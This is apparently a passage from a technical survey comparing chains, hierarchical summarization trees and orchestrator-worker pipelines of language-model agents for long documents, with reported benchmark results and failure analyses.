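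If the gains are real, they must come from recognition. A worker that already knows who Marta is can see why the keys matter. Better odds of survival can't be the reason, because starting with chunk 7 would put Marta's kinship through 64 writings instead of 58 and lower its chance of survival from 0.31 to 0.27. The drawback is that workers no longer read the story in order. If the question is who owns the mill after a series of sales, a worker could easily mistake an early sale for the latest one.

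### Looking back at earlier messages

Shi and colleagues' system, ReMemR1, keeps the document order and saves every message. Along with each new message, the worker writes a short search query. The program finds the saved message that shares the most words with the query and gives it to the next worker. *TreeAgent* (Gu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses saved messages in a similar way for structured data such as web pages.

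Shi and colleagues combine the reward for a correct final answer with smaller rewards at each step. A worker earns one if its message contains more words from the reference answer than the previous message did. Another rewards searches that retrieve answer words missing from both the message and the current chunk. These signals are more precise than MemAgent's, but they favor the answer over the facts that lead to it. In the Marta example, a worker would earn a step reward for writing "mill" but none for recording that Marta is the doctor's daughter.

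With 6,400 documents in the input, ReMemR1 on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 81% on HotpotQA and 50% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 76% and 45% for MemAgent. It also did much better in the reverse-order test. The search added less than two seconds. But the model has to learn what to search for. When Shi and colleagues used the original question as the query at every step, accuracy sometimes fell below plain MemAgent's, by up to 7.9 points.

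Looking back can recover Hunter Davies's birth date, which a worker once wrote down, but not a bequest that no worker recorded. A worker that lacks a fact also can't tell whether an earlier worker dropped it, a later chunk contains it, or the document never mentions it, according to *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026). It may therefore search too early and fill the message with irrelevant text. Ji and colleagues built a test in which the fact that makes earlier details relevant comes late. One task lists events at various locations, then states which locations are in the city that the question asks about. MemAgent did better than the underlying model without a chain, but ReMemR1 did worse.

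### Reading the document again

In MemReread, the chain first reads the whole document in the usual way. If the final message isn't enough to answer the question, the model writes a more specific question and rereads the whole document to answer it. It adds only the new question and its answer to the original message, and it can repeat this up to three times. In the reversed version of the novel, the first reading would end with the fact that the doctor's daughter is called Marta. The new question could be what Marta inherits, so worker 7 would have a specific fact to look for in the second reading.

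The training reward again depends on the final answer, with an adjustment for the number of rereadings. If every attempt at a question succeeds, those with fewer rereadings get more credit, and if every attempt fails, those with more rereadings get more credit. The model learned to reread very little on simple tasks and more often on tasks with several steps.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, with inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, MemReread on a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58%, compared with 46% for ReMemR1 and 45% for MemAgent. Much of the gain came from reading more than once, since the chain still scored 54% when it went through four copies of the document without writing new questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, averaged 57% in a single call. It scored slightly higher than MemReread at 8,000 tokens but fell to 26% at a million, where MemReread scored 45%. Li, Qiu and colleagues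 found that the same DeepSeek model did much better on HotpotQA at 896,000 tokens, so the drop may be specific to the dataset or the model's settings.

MemReread takes three to four times as long as MemAgent. A faster version rereads only the eighth of the chunks that share the most words with the new question. It takes 1.4 times as long as MemAgent, but the score drops to 53%. Ji and colleagues haven't tested the method on summarization or code, and they note that the model can still generate a poor question or combine the evidence wrongly.

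InfMem searches the text during the first reading. Before each chunk, the model decides whether the current message is enough to answer the question. If so, it stops and answers. If not, it writes a query, and the program retrieves passages from anywhere in the document, including parts the chain hasn't reached. The worker then writes a new message from the old one, the next chunk and those passages. This combines a chain with retrieval, and it needs the whole document in advance.

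Wang and colleagues first trained InfMem to imitate successful runs by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for answering correctly, issuing valid search commands, keeping messages within the length limit, and stopping soon after the message first contained enough information to answer. Across four datasets, InfMem beat a trained MemAgent by 8 to 12 points, depending on the model, and took about a quarter of MemAgent's time on average. A more cautious stopping rule added another 2.8 points, which suggests the model sometimes stops too soon.

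The advantage depends on the questions. On SQuAD, whose questions need only one fact, MemAgent on Qwen3-4B beat InfMem 78% to 74% at a million tokens. MemAgent also beat InfMem 66% to 59% on HotpotQA at 28,000 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B. When the worker can find the answer in a single reading, extra passages can displace useful text or mislead it.

### Skimming first

Liang and colleagues avoid some of the rereading by having their system skim the document in advance. It writes a short preview of every chunk, without being given the question, and later uses the previews to choose which chunks to read closely. The worker also gets the previews of neighboring chunks when it updates the message. Including them follows from the paper's proof, because a hint about later text can show which detail to keep. On the question about the mulberry bush, the system read 7 of the 23 chunks closely, kept Davies's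 birth date even after reading about the nursery rhyme, and answered correctly.

On HotpotQA, with inputs of up to 896,000 tokens, the system averaged 79%, compared with 77% for ReMemR1 and 76% for MemAgent, all on 7-billion-parameter models. It used 29% more tokens than MemAgent. Liang and colleagues also ran 4-billion-parameter versions of InfMem and MemReread, which scored 68% and 45%. Their smaller size makes the comparison with MemAgent unfair. Even so, MemReread's 31-point deficit is hard to reconcile with the results of Ji and colleagues, who found it well ahead on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the ranking of these systems is far from settled.

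Liang and colleagues also counted how many of the supporting facts remained in the final message. MemAgent retained 66% of them. A version of the new system that read every chunk retained 86%, yet it answered 75% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than MemAgent. One reason may be that some of MemAgent's losses were harmless, since a chain no longer needs a linking fact after using it to find the answer. Another is that the final call can fail even when it has the evidence. Liang and colleagues traced 63 errors in their selective system to specific stages: 8 to choosing the wrong chunks, 22 to updating the message and 33 to writing the final answer.

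## How a tree of summarizers works, and what merging loses

In a chain, a fact from the opening chapter can be lost at any later chunk, because the running message is rewritten each time. A tree of summarizers, also called hierarchical merging, rewrites each fact only a few times, but each merge has to discard far more than one update of a running message does.

### The algorithm

The program cuts the document into n chunks, c_1 to c_n. The designer chooses b, the number of summaries that one agent merges at a time. The program then runs these steps:

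```
S = [summarize(c_1), ..., summarize(c_n)]
while S holds more than one summary:
    split S into groups of b neighboring summaries
    S = [merge(group 1), merge(group 2), ...]
return the summary left in S
```

For the example novel, if each summary is 1,000 tokens long and b is 8, the tree makes 64 + 8 + 1 = 73 calls in three rounds, while the chain makes 65 calls in sequence. When n is a power of b, the tree makes (bn − 1)/(b − 1) calls in 1 + log_b n rounds.

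The agents read nearly the same amount of text in both designs. In each, the workers read 512,000 tokens of the novel. The tree's merging agents also read 72,000 tokens of summaries, and the chain's agents also read 64,000 tokens of messages if the running message is 1,000 tokens long.

A larger b gives fewer levels but harsher merges. These are the options for the novel:

| Summaries per merge | Calls | Rounds | Tokens read in each merge | Average tokens kept from each summary |
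|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 7 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 85 | 4 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 8 | 73 | 3 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 64 | 65 | 2 | 64,000 | 16 |

With eight summaries per merge, every fact goes through three compressions, and each one reduces the text to an eighth. A chain update is much gentler on what the message already contains. Suppose every chunk gets an equal share of the running message. When worker 50 adds its chunk, the share of each earlier chunk falls from 1/49 to 1/50 of the message, a cut of 2%. A merge cuts each summary by 87.5%. The overall reduction is the same, because

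1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 63/64 = 1/64 = 1/8 × 1/8.

In both designs, an average chunk ends up with about 16 tokens, or 12 words, in the final text. The chain reduces chunk 1 to that length in 63 cuts, most of them tiny, while the tree does it in two large ones.

In the earlier calculation, each chain worker kept a fact with probability 0.98, and an average of 56% of facts reached the manager. A tree matches that average if each of its three compressions keeps a fact with probability about 0.82. In the tree, facts from the beginning and end of the book are also equally likely to survive, since every chunk goes through the same number of compressions.

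### From OpenAI's book summaries to NexusSum

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels this way in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, so each step shortened a small piece of text by a factor of five to ten, and long books needed several levels. The researchers wanted to test whether people could supervise a model on a task too long for them to check directly. Labelers could judge a single step without reading the book, because they only had to compare the new summary with the short text it summarized.

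For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but its average was well below that of human writers. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the individual steps that produced them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level.

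They also had a separate model answer NarrativeQA questions, first from the final summary alone and then from the summaries one level below it, joined together. Its answers scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the lower-level ones on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. The last merge had evidently removed facts that some of the questions needed.

Merging is harder when the reports disagree. *LongAgent* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-level tree to answer questions, in which a lead agent sends questions to workers that each hold one chunk of the text. Workers whose chunk contained the answer were usually right, but the others often made one up. Training the workers on more unanswerable questions raised the rate of correct refusals from 51% to 79%, but made them slightly worse at questions they could answer. Even at 79%, if 50 workers receive a question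 and only one has the answer, about ten of the others will invent one.

LongAgent resolves the conflict as follows:

1. The lead agent ignores workers that report no answer and groups the rest by the answer they gave.
2. It picks one worker from each of two groups, joins their chunks and asks the question again.
3. It removes the group whose answer changed when the worker could read both chunks.
4. It repeats this until only one answer is left.

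In one test, workers were asked where a researcher named Sander had published an article questioning racial preferences in law schools. Twenty-two answered the Wall Street Journal and one gave the correct answer, the Yale Law Journal, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The lead agent combined the dissenting worker's chunk of text with one from a worker who had given the other answer, and the combined text yielded the Yale Law Journal. A second comparison eliminated the last group with a wrong answer. Over inputs of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, this procedure raised accuracy by an average of 18.9 points.

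The procedure works because an invented answer has no supporting text. It can't settle a conflict within the document, such as two rival accounts of the will. It also can't recover an answer if the only worker that has it doesn't report it.

LLM×MapReduce, another 2024 system, also gives chunks to workers and has a manager merge their outputs, according to *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The system is named after map-reduce, a programming term for processing pieces separately and then combining the results.

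*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) adapted the tree to novels, films and television scripts. One agent rewrites dialogue as third-person prose, and another summarizes the result eight scenes at a time. The program joins the summaries, cuts them into pieces, and has a third agent shorten each piece. It repeats this up to ten times and stops before the text falls below a target length. None of the three stages checks for contradictions, and because the third agent compresses one piece at a time, a contradiction between distant pieces can easily go unnoticed.

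On a set of film scripts, NexusSum scored 65.7 on BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to one written by a person. A single call scored 54.8. NexusSum's score fell to 63.9 without the dialogue step and to 62.1 without the repeated compression. Some of the gain from compression may come from producing a summary of about the right length.

### Merging compared with updating one summary

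The most detailed comparison of the two designs is *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 summarized 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens each, in chunks of about 4,000 tokens. In one version it merged summaries in a tree, and in the other it updated a single summary chunk by chunk, as in a chain, and compressed it whenever it grew too long. Annotators read the summaries but not the books, marked every passage that confused them, and wrote down what they wanted to know.

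They marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. The most common problem was a person, place or thing that appeared without enough explanation, which happened 3.7 times per 100 sentences with merging and 7.3 times with updating. Inconsistencies were the only kind of problem that merging did not reduce, at about one per 100 sentences in both versions.

When annotators compared the two versions of a summary, they preferred the updated one for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged one in 11%. They preferred the merged one for structure, by 59% to 35%, and overall by a smaller margin, 54% to 44%. The merged summaries may be more coherent partly because they include less detail, since a reader can't be confused by a character the summary never mentions.

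Chang and colleagues then automated the test by having GPT-4 look for confusing sentences and scoring each summary by the percentage of sentences without a problem. With chunks of about 2,000 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 with merging and 78.6 with updating. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, it scored 90.3 with merging and 90.9 with updating. An average book needs about 93 of the small chunks but only three of the large ones, so the number of updates seems to have caused the incoherence. A current model that can read a whole novel in a few large chunks may therefore gain little from merging.

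Kim and Kim offer a newer but weak comparison. On BookSum, NexusSum scored 18.27 for word overlap with the reference summaries, while the 2024 chain scored 17.47. The NexusSum test covered only 17 books. NexusSum also used Mistral Large while the chain used Claude 3 Opus, and that difference, or a difference in summary length, could explain the 0.8-point gap.

Neither comparison shows which design is more faithful to the book. Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, though they noticed factual errors in both versions. In summaries of the novel *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as a character's mother, and GPT-4 got his parentage right in one place and wrong in another.

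Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, measured faithfulness, but they compared merging with a single call, not with a chain. The single call included as much of each document as fitted into 128,000 tokens. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, merging lowered an automatic score for agreement with the source from 60.7 to 55.8 on novels and from 79.3 to 72.9 on court documents. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the differences were 0.1 and 1.3 points. A stronger model apparently adds fewer errors when merging.

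### Losing the links between chunks

In the novel, chunk 7 belongs to the first group of eight and chunk 50 to the seventh, so only the manager sees both facts about Marta. For the answer to appear, five outputs have to be right: those of the two workers, the two agents that merge their groups, and the manager. In the chain, 58 had to be right. But the inputs to worker 50 and to the agent that merges its group don't show who Marta is, so either agent can now leave out the keys.

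Missing context also leads workers to misread their own chunks. Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A detail can also survive every merge but lose the context that shows why it matters. In a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, one version of their model wrote that Obama "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

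Wu and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by giving each worker as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. These summaries provide context for a late chapter, but a worker on an early chapter still has no information that a casual remark will later solve the murder. The method also makes the tree slower, because each worker has to wait for the ones before it.

Some information is spread so thinly across a book that no single agent sees enough of it to include it in a summary. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of growing love or resentment, each too slight to belong in a chapter summary. Eight agents can each leave out one such sign as unimportant because none has information about what the others found. The theme then disappears from the book's summary, even though no agent has made an obvious mistake.

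### Errors that merging adds

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that their sources don't support. A merging agent can repeat a hallucination without any sign that something is wrong. If a worker reports a marriage proposal that never happened, the agent above it summarizes its input correctly by including the proposal. The labelers in the OpenAI project would have approved that summary, since they judged each summary only against its direct input. The final summary can therefore be false even if every merge passes this check.

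Merging also creates new errors. An agent that turns eight separate reports into continuous prose has to write how the events are related, and the reports may not contain that information. Suppose Marta has the keys to the mill in one summary of the novel, and the mill burns down in another. An agent that writes "Marta burns down the mill" has invented the connection. In one summary from the tests by Chang and colleagues, a character marries his brother off to a woman named Cynthia, which puzzled an annotator who had understood Cynthia to be the brothers' mother.

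### Whose contributions disappear

The final summary averages only 12 words per chunk of the book, so it must leave out most of the book, and the selection can be unbalanced. For example, the best OpenAI summary of *A Promised Land* begins with Obama winning the presidency, while the best human summary also covers his childhood, his marriage and the strain that politics put on his family.

In a political debate, such omissions can be unfair to the people left out. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from each summary alone, and the researchers scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. A speaker whom the summary ignored got a score near zero.

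They compared three designs:

- In the simplest, one call summarized the whole debate.
- In a one-level tree, an agent summarized each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a final agent merged the results.
- In a two-level tree, the middle agents grouped the material by theme. One summarized all the positions in the debate, another all the arguments, and so on, before the final merge.

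When one call summarized the whole debate, the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the speakers in the middle. Two Claude models favored early speakers, and GPT-5 showed little preference. An instruction to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on these patterns. The two-level tree largely removed them, although GPT-5 and the Claude models became somewhat less accurate on the first speakers. With the one-level tree, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 did even worse on the middle speakers. The final agent in that tree still had to read about 25 speech summaries in order, and may have neglected the middle of the list in the same way.

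Grouping by theme may matter as much as the number of levels. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Ravaut and colleagues that hierarchical summarizing improved results on scientific papers, which have a regular structure, but worsened them on every other kind of text tested.

Two other biases persisted in the tree. Several models included more of left-of-center parties' contributions. In Phi-4 this bias was measurable only in the tree, because a single call left out too many speakers for a difference between parties to show. The summaries also represented speakers of other languages less accurately than English speakers, and merging brought the Claude models almost no improvement. The language result is less certain, because the gap remained when the models worked from official English translations, and errors in translation or in the multilingual scoring may account for part of it.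 The results for parties suggest that splitting a debate can get a model to cover every speech, but doesn't change how it selects points from them.

### Returning more than the question asks

A merge can also fail because the workers answered exactly the question they received. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 4, 9 and 30 and another contains 6, 8 and 50. The second smallest number overall is 6. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its own chunk, the manager receives 9 and 8 and cannot recover the 6, however it is instructed.

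Each worker can solve this by returning its two smallest numbers. The manager then receives 4, 9, 6 and 8 and picks 6, the second smallest. This always works because at most one number in the whole list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be among the two smallest in its chunk. In a tree with several levels, every merging agent must also pass on its two smallest numbers, and only the manager can pick the answer. To find the k-th smallest number, each agent has to pass on its k smallest.

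Other questions require workers to return different information. For an average, each worker must return a total and a count. To count the characters who inherit something, workers must return names, because the same heir may appear in several chunks and adding separate counts would include that person more than once. The median is much harder because it could be any number in a chunk, even the smallest or largest, so a worker that sees only its own chunk can't safely discard anything.

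For the question about Marta, a worker that is asked what the doctor's daughter inherits should likewise report every inheritance in its chunk, with the heir's name, and anything that identifies the doctor's family. Most of these details will turn out to be useless, and they take up space in the merge.

Xu and colleagues use a separate agent, called a planner, to work out what the workers should return. The planner rewrites the user's question into instructions for the workers and the manager, tries them on a few examples, and revises them after mistakes. On finding numbers and on multiple-choice questions about long documents, these instructions gave better results than hand-written ones that just had each worker solve its own part of the problem.

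### Bringing evidence back into the merge

LongAgent goes back to the original chunks to settle conflicts, while Ou and Lapata give every merging agent some of the original text. They tested three ways of choosing that text: using a small program trained to pick out important sentences, searching for passages similar to the summary, and having the model cite passages as it wrote. They then either added the chosen text to the summaries or replaced the summaries with it.

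The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on novels, with the sentence-picking program. The first score reflects how many individual facts a summary shares with one written by an expert. The second is an automatic measure of how well the summary agrees with the book. For the last column, Ou and Lapata manually checked the claims in summaries of a single novel.

| Method | Facts shared with expert summary | Agreement with source | Correct claims, one novel |
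|---|---|---|---|
| One call, truncated input | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Summaries with source sentences attached | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Source sentences in place of summaries | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

Attaching source sentences improved all three figures, but the evidence that it makes summaries more faithful is weak. Agreement with the source rose by less than a point. The share of correct claims rose much more, but the percentages are consistent with summaries of only 22 claims each, which would make the gain three claims. On court documents, the figure for shared facts rose by only 1.5 points.

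Replacing the summaries with retrieved passages was clearly a mistake. The resulting text often agreed well with the source because it stayed close to the original wording, but it included too much casual conversation and scene description. A sentence from a novel usually describes one moment, while a sentence of summary can cover a chapter. When Ou and Lapata enlarged the 8-billion-parameter model's merging window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and filled it with retrieved passages, its score for shared facts rose only from 23.3 to 27.9. The same model scored 38.4 with the smaller window when they attached passages to the summaries instead.

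The attached text is about as long as the summaries, so each merge has roughly twice as much input. Less of the original text remains at each higher level, because each level selects from the passages that the level below kept. In the example novel, the manager would receive about 8,000 of the original 512,000 tokens. It can correct a misreading of chunk 7 only if those tokens include the relevant passage.

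Agents can also repair a merged summary. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (Shen and Guo, 2026) uses two agents to question the writer about the summary's content and accuracy, and a third to keep each revision only if it seems better. On an automatic test of factual consistency, this method scored higher than a single call in four of six pairings of model and dataset, but higher than an earlier method that works on segments in only two. One of the single-call results has identical figures for both datasets, which is probably a copying error. The articles averaged only about 5,200 words in one dataset and 2,900 in the other, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on books.

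TreeAgent, which Gu and colleagues published in November 2026, is a chain despite its name. It reads data with a built-in hierarchy, such as a web page or a database record with nested fields. Unlike an ordinary chain, it cuts the input at the boundaries of complete records where possible and labels each piece with its place in the hierarchy. To carry evidence up the hierarchy, it also saves every running message, as ReMemR1 does. When the chain reaches the last piece of a larger unit, the program searches the messages saved after each part of that unit and gives the worker the passages that share the most words with the question.

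Keeping records whole could easily produce more pieces, and therefore more updates, because records rarely fill a piece exactly. Gu and colleagues prove that a higher size limit prevents this for a row of neighboring records. If ordinary pieces hold C tokens, the new limit is 2C − 1. The program fills each piece until the next record no longer fits, so any two neighboring pieces together hold at least 2C tokens. Adding this up over all neighboring pairs, N pieces with W tokens in total satisfy

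2C(N − 1) ≤ 2W − 2,

and so N is at most W/C, rounded up, which is the number of ordinary pieces.

Gu and colleagues added TreeAgent to four existing chains, including MemAgent and ReMemR1, without further training. On inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens, the average score rose from 39.5% to 43.1%. Cutting at record boundaries added 1.9 points, the labels 0.4 and the links to saved messages 1.4. The links helped in 15 of 16 combinations of chain and data format, but the benefit varied widely. They raised InfMem's score on one format by seven points, while all three changes together raised MemAgent's average score by less than one point. The method needed only 4% to 8% more model calls.

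A tree of summarizers could use similar links to let the manager search the workers' original summaries as well as read the merged ones. As with ReMemR1, the manager could recover only what a worker had written down.

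## Pipelines of specialized roles and managers that assign work

In the designs described so far, every worker does the same task on a different piece of text. Designers also split jobs, such as writing software or researching a market, into different kinds of tasks. A program can't split these jobs by counting tokens, so either the designer chooses one set of tasks for all jobs, as in a role pipeline, or an agent chooses the tasks for each request, as in a system with an orchestrator.

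### Role pipelines

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, organized their agents like a software company. In MetaGPT, a product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, an architect turns the requirements into a design, engineers turn the design into code, and a tester checks the code. The agents form a chain, each with a different job, and each message between them is a document of a fixed type.

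*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined both systems. ChatDev goes through design, coding and testing phases, each divided into smaller steps. In each step, two agents, such as a chief technology officer and the programmer it instructs, talk until one of them writes an agreed closing phrase. ChatDev's instructions encourage the assisting agent to ask for details before it answers.

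The roles are only instructions and add nothing to the model's knowledge. But the pipeline gives each agent a narrower task and a shorter context, and it produces intermediate documents that a person can inspect. Requirements can still be lost between documents, as facts are lost from a running message. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts ordinary notation such as "Qd4", it produced one that takes pairs of coordinates instead.

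### One question, down and back up

An orchestrator is useful when nobody can predict what subtasks a job will need. It reads the request, writes a subtask for each worker, starts the workers and reads their reports. It then either writes more subtasks or merges the reports into an answer. Claude's Research feature works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). The workers search the web in parallel, each in its own context window. When the orchestrator has enough material, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the answer to the documents that support them.

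Suppose a user who makes brake controllers asks which carmakers lost the most production to the chip shortage of 2021, and whether those companies have since changed how they buy chips. The user wants to know whom to approach as a customer. An orchestrator might divide the work like this:

| Agent | What it receives | What it never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | An instruction to list the production each carmaker lost in 2021 | The user's reason for asking, and the other subtasks |
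| Worker B | An instruction to explain how carmakers bought chips before 2021 | Worker A's list |
| Worker C | An instruction to find changes in chip buying since 2021 | Worker A's list |
| Orchestrator | The user's request and three reports | Most of the pages the workers read |
| Citation agent | The finished report and the documents | Why a worker preferred one document to another |

Worker C has the same difficulty as the worker who read about Marta's keys. It has to look for changes without knowing which carmakers matter, so it may report on two that publish a lot about their purchasing but lost little production. The orchestrator can fix this in a second round by giving a new worker the names from worker A's list. But in the system Anthropic described, the orchestrator has to wait for a whole set of workers to finish and can't redirect one midway.

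More information is lost when workers report back to the orchestrator. If each worker reads 100,000 tokens and returns 1,000, the orchestrator receives 1% of what they read. Worker A might find two estimates for one carmaker, one that counts canceled cars and one that also counts delayed cars, and choose the larger. If it reports only the number, the orchestrator may rank the carmaker against others whose figures leave out delays. The citation agent would find nothing wrong, because the number appears in the source.

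Anthropic's engineers also had trouble with the instructions. At first they let the orchestrator give workers short ones, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker then investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions. The engineers responded with explicit rules: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

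### What Anthropic measured

With Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, the system outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores. One test question was to list every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The system found the answer, but the single agent, which searched sequentially, did not. That question is unusually easy to split among workers, because none of them needs to know who sits on another company's board.

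The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Only a comparison at equal token use could separate the two effects.

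The orchestrator started three to five workers at once, and each worker used at least three tools at once. This parallel work cut the time spent on complex questions by up to 90%.

The programmer Simon Willison had doubted that using several prompts was worth the trouble when one careful prompt was usually enough. After reading Anthropic's account, Willison (2025) wrote that he was "sold on multi-agent LLM systems now".

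### Decisions that nobody states

One day before Anthropic's post, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). In its example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*. It asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that flies up and down. The first worker misunderstands and makes scenery in the style of *Super Mario Bros.* The second makes a bird that doesn't look or move like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine these mismatched parts.

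Copying the user's request to both workers would help, but real requests usually follow a long conversation in which any detail might matter. Yan therefore recommends giving agents the full record of earlier work rather than selected messages. Even with the full record, two workers running at the same time could choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is drawing. Every action involves small decisions that the instructions don't cover, and when two workers decide differently, their results conflict.

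An orchestrator could settle the visual style before it splits the work, but only if it predicts that style will be a problem. Likewise, in the carmaker example, an instruction to count only canceled cars would have made the figures comparable, but the orchestrator would have needed information about the two ways of counting before the research was done.

Yan's alternative is a single agent that does everything in order. When a task is too long for the agent's context window, a second model compresses the history into a summary of the main events and decisions, and the agent continues from that. The summary is a running message, so it can lose information in the same ways a chain does. Yan says this compression is hard to get right and that Cognition had trained a smaller model for it.

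The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems suit tasks that divide into independent parts, and that most coding has fewer such parts than research does. Yan accepted workers that only answer questions, and gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an example. At that time, Claude Code never ran a worker in parallel with the main agent and rarely let one write code. If two research reports use different definitions, a manager can notice the difference and ask again, but two pieces of code built on different assumptions may not run.

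### One writer and many advisers

By April 2026 Cognition was selling multi-agent systems itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against several agents writing in parallel, but recommends designs where one agent writes and others advise it.

In the simplest pipeline, one agent writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes the coding agent Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best with none of the writer's context, and Yan gives two explanations for this. A reviewer without the instructions has to work out from the code what it does, so it may question something the user wrongly asked for. It also has a short context, while the writer may have accumulated hours of commands and abandoned ideas. The writer then uses its fuller knowledge of the request to decide which reported bugs to fix. Yan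 doesn't say how many reports are false alarms, or how many bugs the writer would find by rereading its own code.

A reviewer doesn't have to produce anything that fits with the writer's code, so a difference in their assumptions is useful. The earlier advice to share everything applies to agents whose outputs must fit together.

In another design, a cheap model does the work and calls an expensive one when it gets stuck. Cognition's small model, SWE-1.5, was not good enough at recognizing when to call the expensive model or what to include in the request. The design worked better with two strong models, Claude and GPT, each handling the subtasks it was better at. Yan notes that Anthropic had recently released a trial version of a similar feature that lets its smaller models call its larger ones.

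Devin can now also act as an orchestrator. One copy splits a large task, starts other copies and coordinates them. This is hard to reconcile with the single-writer rule, since the other copies do parts of the work, and Yan admits that coherence took more effort than expected. The orchestrator tended to give overly detailed instructions about code it had barely read. Agents wrongly assumed that their workers had the same information they did. A worker that found something relevant to another's task did not pass it on unless Cognition had specifically arranged for it to.

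Other developers have assigned large groups of agents to single projects, including a 200,000-line web browser and a 100,000-line C compiler. Yan objects that these projects have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. A compiler either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't, so a conflict between two agents soon becomes visible.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 records of multi-agent runs from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Flaws in system design, such as agents that repeat steps or don't recognize when to stop, made up 44.2% of the failures. Problems between agents accounted for 32.3%, and inadequate checking for 23.5%.

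To test whether the definitions were clear, expert annotators labeled 15 traces and compared the results. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 94% of labels and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.88. However, a language model labeled the full collection, and its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77. The percentages therefore depend on a less reliable labeler than 0.88 suggests.

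Five of the modes concern what happens at a handoff. The table illustrates them with the question about carmakers.

| Mode | Share of failures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Worker A isn't told whether delayed cars count as lost, and guesses |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Worker C reports that a new buying policy is only a proposal, and the orchestrator writes that it is in force |
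| Withholding information | 0.85% | Worker A reads that a strike caused part of one company's losses, and leaves this out |
| Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | The citation agent confirms that a source exists, but doesn't look for the number in it |
| Incorrect checks | 9.1% | The citation agent approves a figure for 2021 after finding it in a table for 2022 |

One real trace shows two of these modes together. An orchestrator told a worker to log in to a phone service with an email address. The worker had read in the documentation that the service required a phone number but did not report this, and the orchestrator did not ask why the login kept failing. Cemri and colleagues illustrate incomplete checking with another chess program from ChatDev. The agents confirmed that the code compiled, but not that the game followed the rules of chess.

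The first three modes in the table add up to less than 10% of failures. Repeated steps made up 15.7%, and actions that didn't match the agent's own reasoning made up another 13.2%. A single agent can make both mistakes. Bad communication may still matter more than these shares suggest, because labelers can easily see a repeated step in a trace but can spot withheld information only if they notice what a message leaves out.

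The shares also depend on how the systems were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures of agents with private information. It notes that the systems in the earlier collection shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and it finds no counterpart to repeated steps, lost conversation history or restarted conversations when each agent keeps its own context.

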